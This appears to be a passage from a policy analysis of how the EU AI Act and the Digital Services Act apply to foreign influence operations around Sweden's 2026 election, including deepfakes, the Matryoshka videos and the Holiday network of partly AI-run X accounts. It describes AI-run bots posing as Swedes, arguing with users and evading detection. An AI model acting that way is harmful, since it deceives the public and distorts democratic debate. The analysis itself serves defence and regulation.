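The agency supported the inquiry's proposals on 19 February 2026 in *Remissvar SOU 2025:101* (Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar, 2026), calling the transparency duties central to psychological defence. It acknowledged that their main weakness is that foreign powers often direct influence from outside the EU, which can limit the Act's direct effect on them. It therefore asked for complementary measures, though it named none, and a clear structure for cooperation.

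The agency's most ambitious point concerned Article 5, which bans certain uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. The agency noted that hostile actors use manipulative techniques and exploit vulnerable groups, both of which the article mentions, and concluded that supervisors must be able to handle influence operations that the article covers. This conclusion is hard to dispute as worded, but the conditions in the official text (EUR-Lex, 2024) suggest that the article covers few such operations.

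The prohibition in Article 5(1)(a) covers only AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

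The video of the fake minister is certainly deceptive, but arguably the person who ordered it is the deceiver, not the AI system. A chatbot that tailors false claims to each voter would fit the wording better. IMY would also have to show that the video changed people's decisions, which is difficult because voters have many reasons for their choices. Harm would be even harder to show, because the Act's preamble mentions physical and psychological health and financial interests in particular, whereas the agency warned of reduced trust, polarisation and damage to democratic processes. The case would be much stronger if the fake minister told people that contaminated tap water was safe to drink.

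Article 5(1)(b) may suit the agency's argument better. It bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely, and the preamble gives ethnic and religious minorities as an example. If an AI-driven version of the LVU campaign frightened Muslim parents into keeping a sick child away from health care, the victims, the changed behaviour and the harm would all be fairly concrete. IMY would still have to reach the people responsible, so the ban is most likely to work against a company within the EU that sells or runs such a system.

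IMY objected to sharing responsibility for Article 5 with PTS and the financial supervisor, because the three authorities might disagree on what is prohibited. The government's temporary decision kept the division. Neither IMY nor PTS mentioned foreign influence in its reply. IMY wanted SEK 10 million more in 2027 and another 10 million in 2028, mainly to guide law enforcement bodies. PTS wanted to start with innovation and advice to smaller companies.

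The agency also asked to work closely with IMY on AI systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote. The Act classes these as high-risk, so their providers' duties include managing risks, keeping documentation and allowing human oversight. A party's chatbot for persuading voters could be one such system. The classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so an ordinary video generator is not high-risk even if someone uses it to make a deepfake of a minister. Most of these duties will not apply until December 2027, because the Omnibus postponed them by 16 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

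Secrecy may cause cooperation to fail. PTS told the government that it has had great difficulty sharing information from its work on the Digital Services Act, and that it has been unable to forward some of it even to the other authorities responsible for that law. It feared the same problem under the AI Act. The Psychological Defence Agency is in a weaker position because it is not a supervisor. It can send PTS or IMY its own analysis of a suspected deepfake, and they can act on it, but it has no guarantee of learning what they find.

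## Systemic risk, platform duties and the Holiday bot network

Article 50 puts no duty on a platform that only distributes a deepfake. The Digital Services Act regulates platforms, but mostly how they run their services rather than the content of individual posts. Its strictest rules apply to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and which the European Commission has formally designated. X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok are all in this group. According to *First Formal Proceedings Launched by Commission under DSA* (Pingen, 2024), X must therefore identify and address systemic risks, tell users promptly about moderation decisions, avoid deceptive design, keep an archive of advertisements and give researchers access to data.

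### Assessing and mitigating systemic risk

Under Article 34, a very large platform must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, and again before it launches a function likely to have a critical impact on them. These risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", a phrase the European Commission (2024) quotes in its election guidelines. Such a risk can exist even if every post involved is lawful and none is false. The platform must also examine whether people are deliberately manipulating the service, for instance with fake or automated accounts.

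*Article 35* then requires the platform to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks it has found, paying particular attention to how those measures affect fundamental rights. The platform can, for example, change its design, its moderation, its terms of use or its recommender system (the software that selects what each user sees).

Marking deepfakes is item (k) on the same list. The list begins with "may include, where applicable", so a platform does not break the law merely by leaving deepfakes unmarked. The European Commission would have to show that the platform's measures as a whole were inadequate. That would be fairly easy if the platform had named political deepfakes as a serious risk and done nothing about them, and much harder if it had reduced their reach in some other way.

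A platform that does use the measure can mark material that Article 50 of the AI Act does not cover. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the wording, which covers any "generated or manipulated" image, audio or video that resembles something real and falsely appears authentic. The measure also includes a simple tool with which users can indicate such material. It applies regardless of whether the maker used AI, lives in Sweden or acted in a personal capacity. X could therefore prominently mark the fake video of the defence minister that a private person made at home, although Article 50 does not require anyone to label it.

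The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes in *The EU's high stakes bet on taming deepfakes* that labelling, not removal, is the main remedy for a deepfake that is deceptive but otherwise legal. This is a fair reading of item (k). But a platform's own terms can go further, and many platforms remove legal material.

### Who enforces the duties

Only the European Commission supervises compliance with Articles 34 and 35. It can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. It shares supervision of most other duties with the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU establishment, which for X is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act* describes the Irish regulator as supporting the Commission, which can demand information, carry out inspections and impose interim measures during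 an investigation.

PTS is Sweden's coordinator, and the Agency for the Media is one of the other Swedish supervisors. PTS can act against services established in Sweden, but it cannot fine X or order it to change its recommender system. It can ask the Irish coordinator to look into a suspected breach that affects users in Sweden, and the European Commission to assess whether a very large platform has neglected its systemic risks. The Psychological Defence Agency can make neither request. It may write to X or the Commission like anyone else, but it has to persuade PTS if it wants a Swedish authority to make a formal request.

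### Why notices fit lawful disinformation poorly

The Digital Services Act has a faster procedure for individual posts. Platforms must let anyone report illegal content, and they must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations that a national coordinator has approved for their expertise. Public bodies can qualify, so if PTS, the Swedish coordinator, approved the agency, platforms would have to prioritise its notices, but only those about content that breaks EU or national law.

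Swedish law has no general ban on political lies. For example, it is legal to claim that the government plans to abolish child benefit, even if the sender knows this is false and the claim is therefore disinformation. Enarsson, in *Countering ‘Lawful but Awful’ Disinformation Online*, argues that the EU avoids censoring such content by relying on the concept of systemic risk. She also finds that EU rules seldom define disinformation precisely and that the European Commission depends heavily on soft law, such as non-binding guidelines and codes.

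On 18 August 2026, less than a month before the Swedish election, a Russian operation called Matryoshka published at least six fake news videos on X, one of them imitating the newspaper Dagens Nyheter. Their targets included the Moderates, the Christian Democrats, Ukraine and Ukrainian refugees. Another video two days later dismissed Russian election interference as a myth. In *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*, Nazari and Smirnova describe how their organisations tried to have the videos removed. The organisations could not report them simply as foreign disinformation, so on 22 August they reported them as illegal impersonation. They argued that the operation's material broke Swedish trademark law and the criminal law on defamation.

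X rejected the notices the next evening, saying that the content was not subject to removal under Swedish rules on scams and fraud, although this did not quite match the complaint. It removed the videos a day later, six days after they appeared. By then the operation had moved on to the French presidential election. Each post about the Swedish election had between 133,000 and 211,000 views, but Nazari and Smirnova attribute many of these views to fake accounts and found little engagement from real users.

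Matryoshka's videos typically combine stock footage, overlaid text and ominous music. Such videos can be made without AI, so Article 50 may not apply to them. Item (k) could apply, since a manipulated video with a real broadcaster's logo falsely appears authentic.

### The Holiday network

On 31 August 2026, the Psychological Defence Agency (MPF) published a report on a network of about 1,200 partly AI-run accounts on X, which it gave the working name Holiday. According to MPF (2026), the accounts had made more than 50,000 posts, comments and shares, and were used against Sweden and several other countries in 2025 and 2026.

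The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, found the first accounts. It had taken part in an agency-led exercise to improve its ability to detect and handle malign information influence. The agency's analysts later established that the accounts belonged to a larger network. This is good evidence for the resilience approach, because an institution with no special responsibility for influence operations noticed accounts that X had apparently missed or tolerated.

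The accounts in the Swedish part of the network were all more than ten years old and had similar creation dates. In spring 2025 they changed their usernames and deleted traces of earlier activity. They had AI-generated profile pictures and few followers, and manipulated location data made them appear to be in Sweden.

In the first phase, during spring 2025, some of the network's accounts warmly praised proposals by ministers and opposition parties, while others condemned the same proposals. Each account kept a consistent persona, either for or against the government and interested in immigration, the economy or the climate. The accounts also wrote about football and looking forward to the holidays, probably to seem more human. The network went quiet towards the end of 2025. The agency's possible explanations include a planned break for development, new instructions from the client and an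 attempt to avoid detection.

A few months later the network returned for a second phase, larger and more autonomous. It was active around the clock and addressed real users directly, including some large Swedish accounts. Its language had improved, with sarcasm, humour and better rhetoric. The bot accounts followed trending topics and joined pile-ons against politicians, authorities, companies and media organisations. Their posts got more views and likes than before, and real users replied to them.

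These figures measure only the accounts' activity, which averaged about 40 contributions per account from a total of 50,000. Nothing in the agency's report shows that the contributions changed anyone's opinion or vote. Their most likely effect was to make Swedes on X seem angrier and more divided than they were.

The agency sees clear signs that a supplier in East Asia created the network. The supplier advertises on Telegram and also offers hacking, running smear campaigns and publishing people's private information to frighten them. A customer can buy hundreds or thousands of ready-made accounts, or pay the supplier to run them. Some Holiday accounts had previously appeared under other names and in other languages in campaigns aimed at the United States, China and Taiwan, probably for different clients.

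In the Swedish case, the agency says it has evidence that a state ordered the network, but it does not name the state, and nobody has made a definitive technical attribution. Malign information influence requires a foreign actor, so outsiders cannot check the claim that brings the case within the agency's remit. Buying from a commercial supplier makes such claims even harder to check, because the technical traces lead to the supplier and the client can deny involvement.

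The Holiday case helps to settle what has to be misleading in malign information influence. The posts misled people by giving the impression that many separate Swedes had written them. Many of the posts were opinions on current proposals, and an opinion that climate policy is too expensive is not false.

The agency worked with PTS to alert X to the network. X decided that the accounts broke its own rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which cover accounts that act together under false or misleading identities. It closed all of them in the summer of 2026, before the agency published its report and the final weeks of the campaign began.

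X was enforcing its contract with its users. It was not removing illegal content, and neither PTS nor the European Commission had ordered it to act. The Digital Services Act does require X to assess and reduce the risk of such manipulation, and to apply its terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. X must also give reasons when it suspends an account and let the holder complain. A Swede whose account X had mistaken for a Holiday account would have had that remedy against X, but not against the agency for its tip.

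### What a label would have changed

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, so most, and perhaps all, of the network's activity fell outside it. If the same network had started in September, several of the article's duties would have been relevant, though they fit some parts of the network better than others.

- **The profile pictures.** A synthetic portrait that passes for a photograph is a deepfake on the European Commission's broad reading, but on a literal one only if it resembles somebody real.
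- **The written posts.** A post about what a government bill contains could count as informing the public and so need a label. A sarcastic reply probably would not, and a comment on a football match certainly would not.
- **The conversations.** In the second phase, the accounts talked with real users, so the provider's duty to let people know they are dealing with an AI fits the network best.

The supplier would probably be the deployer if it ran the accounts, and also the provider if it had built the system. It sells partly or wholly illegal services on Telegram, and disclosure would make those services worthless.

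Even if the pictures had been labelled, the labels would have achieved little, since genuine users have AI-generated portraits too, and they would not have revealed the coordination or the client. A notice that an AI was writing the replies would have damaged the operation far more, because few people would keep arguing with a declared bot, and 1,200 of them could not pass for public opinion. Likes and shares have no text or image to label, although they affect what a recommender system promotes.

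Machine-readable marks from commercial generators could still be useful to X as a sign alongside the old accounts, new names and false locations. Rules on inauthentic behaviour are broader in that they would also apply if the supplier had hired 1,200 people to write the posts by hand.

### Goodwill and behaviour

The Holiday approach arguably worked because X chose to cooperate, and X writes its own rules, can loosen them and enforces them unevenly. In a separate investigation, Alliance4Europe and Trollrensics found 8,505 suspicious accounts that appeared to be based in Benin, most of which followed only or almost only Swedish users. InternetUA's *Напередодні виборів у Швеції виявили мережу ботів* (2026) reports that researchers had documented the same network before elections in the Netherlands and Hungary, and that X had restricted, removed or blocked less than 1 per cent of the accounts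 they had already identified. Some of these accounts may have done no harm, since an account can follow Swedes without posting propaganda. But the low figure suggests that the complete removal of Holiday was not normal.

Better enforcement seems technically possible. Nazari and Smirnova report that the small platform Bluesky reacted quickly to Matryoshka and now generally removes its videos before many people see them. Nazari and Smirnova were also able to track parts of the operation through X's own data interface, which suggests that X could too.

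Rules about behaviour have the advantage that nobody has to decide which opinions are acceptable. Some Holiday accounts argued for the government and others against it, and X could close both sets for the same reason. This partly answers the free-expression objection to the agency, because its analysts can report how accounts operate without judging what they say.

In Stockholms universitet's *AI, plattformar och kampen om väljarnas uppmärksamhet* (2026), the EU law scholar Claes Granmar warns against extending platforms' liability much further. If platforms had to prevent unwanted content in advance, they would have to monitor users extensively and might remove lawful speech to protect themselves. He thinks wider liability would threaten open democracy and eventually national security. But he says platforms can do much to help users judge what is authentic.

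Behaviour is not a perfectly neutral criterion either. The agency's warning signs include traces of machine translation and usernames with numbers and random letters. A recent immigrant who uses a translation tool may show both. Activists also coordinate their posts, and some have good reasons to use a false name. Analysts therefore need several independent signs before they report a network, and there were plenty in the Holiday case.

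The two arguments are compatible. Rules on behaviour protect opinions whether a platform applies them voluntarily or under pressure from a regulator. The agency depends on platforms' goodwill because Articles 34 and 35 are weakly enforced. The European Commission could reduce that dependence, without judging any opinions, by treating persistent failure to act on known bot networks as inadequate mitigation. But such a case takes years, so before an election the agency would still have to ask platforms to act.

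### Cooperation around the 2026 election

According to Försvarsdepartementet, the agency belongs to the National Election Network, which the Election Authority organises to protect Swedish elections. The Holiday alert is the clearest public example of cooperation between the agency, PTS and a platform that year. In the Matryoshka case, Nazari and Smirnova alerted X, PTS, the European Commission and the electoral authorities. The material therefore reached the right supervisors, but it is impossible to tell whether their involvement contributed to its removal.

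Meta had decided to allow no advertising about the elections on Facebook and Instagram, which prevented even the Election Authority from advertising its voting information there. On 29 July, less than seven weeks before the vote, the authority announced that Meta would now allow it to do so (Valmyndigheten, 2026).

Before Germany's election in February 2025, the German coordinator held a stress test with the European Commission and large platforms, including X. PTS and the Commission do not appear to have announced a similar exercise for Sweden. The law journal eucrim describes EU-level work with signatories of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation to support authorities dealing with large-scale or cross-border information manipulation. X is not a signatory, and it left the code's predecessor in 2023, when it was still called Twitter.

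### The proceedings against X

The European Commission opened its first case against X on 18 December 2023 and has so far decided only part of it. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the Commission imposed the fine on 5 December 2025 for three breaches, which concerned the misleading blue checkmark, transparency in advertising and researchers' access to data.

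All three matter for influence operations, although none is about disinformation. The market the agency studied sells verified accounts, which are more convincing because the checkmark suggests that the owner's identity has been confirmed. Researchers also need data to discover networks that the platform has not found.

On 15 July 2026 the EU accepted X's plan to fix the violations (BSS, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, 2026). X is nevertheless asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The department accused the European Commission of trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replied that it had a solid case and would defend it.

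The part of the 2023 case most relevant to Holiday concerns illegal content and information manipulation. BABL AI's *EU Announces Formal Proceedings Against Social Media Giant, X, for Potential Violations* describes it as still open, with no fixed deadline, and there appears to have been no decision by early December 2026. On 26 January 2026 the Commission extended the case to cover how X manages the risks of its recommender systems. The same day it opened a new investigation into Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The new investigation concerns manipulated sexual images in particular, and whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions.

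The Grok case, also undecided, exposes a weakness in a system that starts with a company's own risk assessment. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. A platform that can leave out an integrated AI tool can presumably also understate the danger from bot networks. Vergnolle doubts that the Commission can act on contested harms such as disinformation if it fails in a case about sexual images of children, where the illegality is clearest.

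Recent findings against other companies suggest that the Commission is willing to try. On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about fraudulent advertisements, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. Among other failings, it found that Meta had not put in place or adapted measures to detect fake accounts that posted such advertisements in large volumes, often automatically (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The agency would need X to have a similar duty to detect automated fake accounts. But Meta can still contest the finding, and fraud is illegal, unlike Holiday's opinions about climate policy.
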